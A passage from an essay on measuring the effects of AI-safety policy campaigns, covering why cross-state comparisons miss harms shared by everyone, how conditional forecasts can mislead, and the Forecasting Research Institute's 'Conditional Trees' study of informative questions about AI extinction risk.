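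Suppose audit laws do 2 units of good in each of ten states, but the campaign for them also speeds up the race, which does 1 unit of harm in each of the country's 50 states. The states with audits will be 2 units better off than the others, because all 50 suffer the same harm. A comparison between states will therefore show a benefit of 2 per state, or 20 in total. The true total is 20 − 50 = −30, even before counting harm in other countries.

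Adding more states would make the comparison more precise but would not reduce its bias. *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium* (Menzel, 2025) analyzes this kind of problem mathematically, for experiments in which everyone's outcome depends on everyone else's. In some of its examples, a feature of the whole experiment affects individuals but does not differ between them, so no statistical method can estimate its effect from that experiment alone. Estimating it would require running the experiment again with a different value of that feature. Nobody can do that with the worldwide AI race, because there is no second world in which the campaign did not happen.

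Historical comparisons, such as the earlier comparison with the cryptocurrency industry's political network, can fill a little of this gap, but it is difficult to find enough similar cases. Even with ten comparable campaigns, if three had provoked a lasting backlash, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 65%. AI may also differ from the earlier technologies in ways that matter. These comparisons are more useful for estimating how common harms that appear only at scale might be than for deciding whether a particular campaign causes one.

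Conditional forecasts are another partial substitute. Forecasters estimate the chance of a catastrophe if a law passes and if it doesn't. The difference can reflect the circumstances in which the law would pass as well as the law's effect. Forecasters who think the law is useful might still say 12% if it passes and 10% if it doesn't, because legislators are more likely to pass it after a frightening accident, which is itself a sign of danger. Asking forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the law passes avoids this confusion. Their answers will still be opinions about the worldwide race, and nobody can check them against a world that took the other path.

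Forecasting can also help campaigners choose what to measure. For *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI or threats to human survival and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, then which plausible earlier events would change that estimate most. They turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to bet on.

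Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of extinction risk. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information. For example, somebody who puts the risk at 5% might give an event a 20% chance and expect to raise their risk estimate to 13% if it happens and lower it to 3% if it doesn't. That question is informative because either answer would change the estimate and neither is very unlikely. A question about an event that would change the estimate a lot but almost certainly won't happen has little value.

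The researchers then compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective.

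Before the invented campaign begins, a funder could use the same kind of interview to ask supporters and critics what they would expect to see during stage 2 if the campaign were going to cause a backlash, and how much each sign would change their minds. A sign that both sides named would be a good basis for a stopping rule. They might not agree, though. The study found weak evidence that superforecasters learned more from questions about concrete harm, while the experts preferred questions about whether AI was very capable or did what people intended.

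The study is itself a small test of the method, since only eight people supplied the forecasts behind the main comparison. They had to make quick judgements about unlikely events decades away. All the experts were very worried about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of prior opinion. The interviews also took a lot of staff time. McCaslin and colleagues measured how much forecasters expected to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will or should. They suggest comparing the expected changes with the actual ones when the questions start to be settled in 2030.
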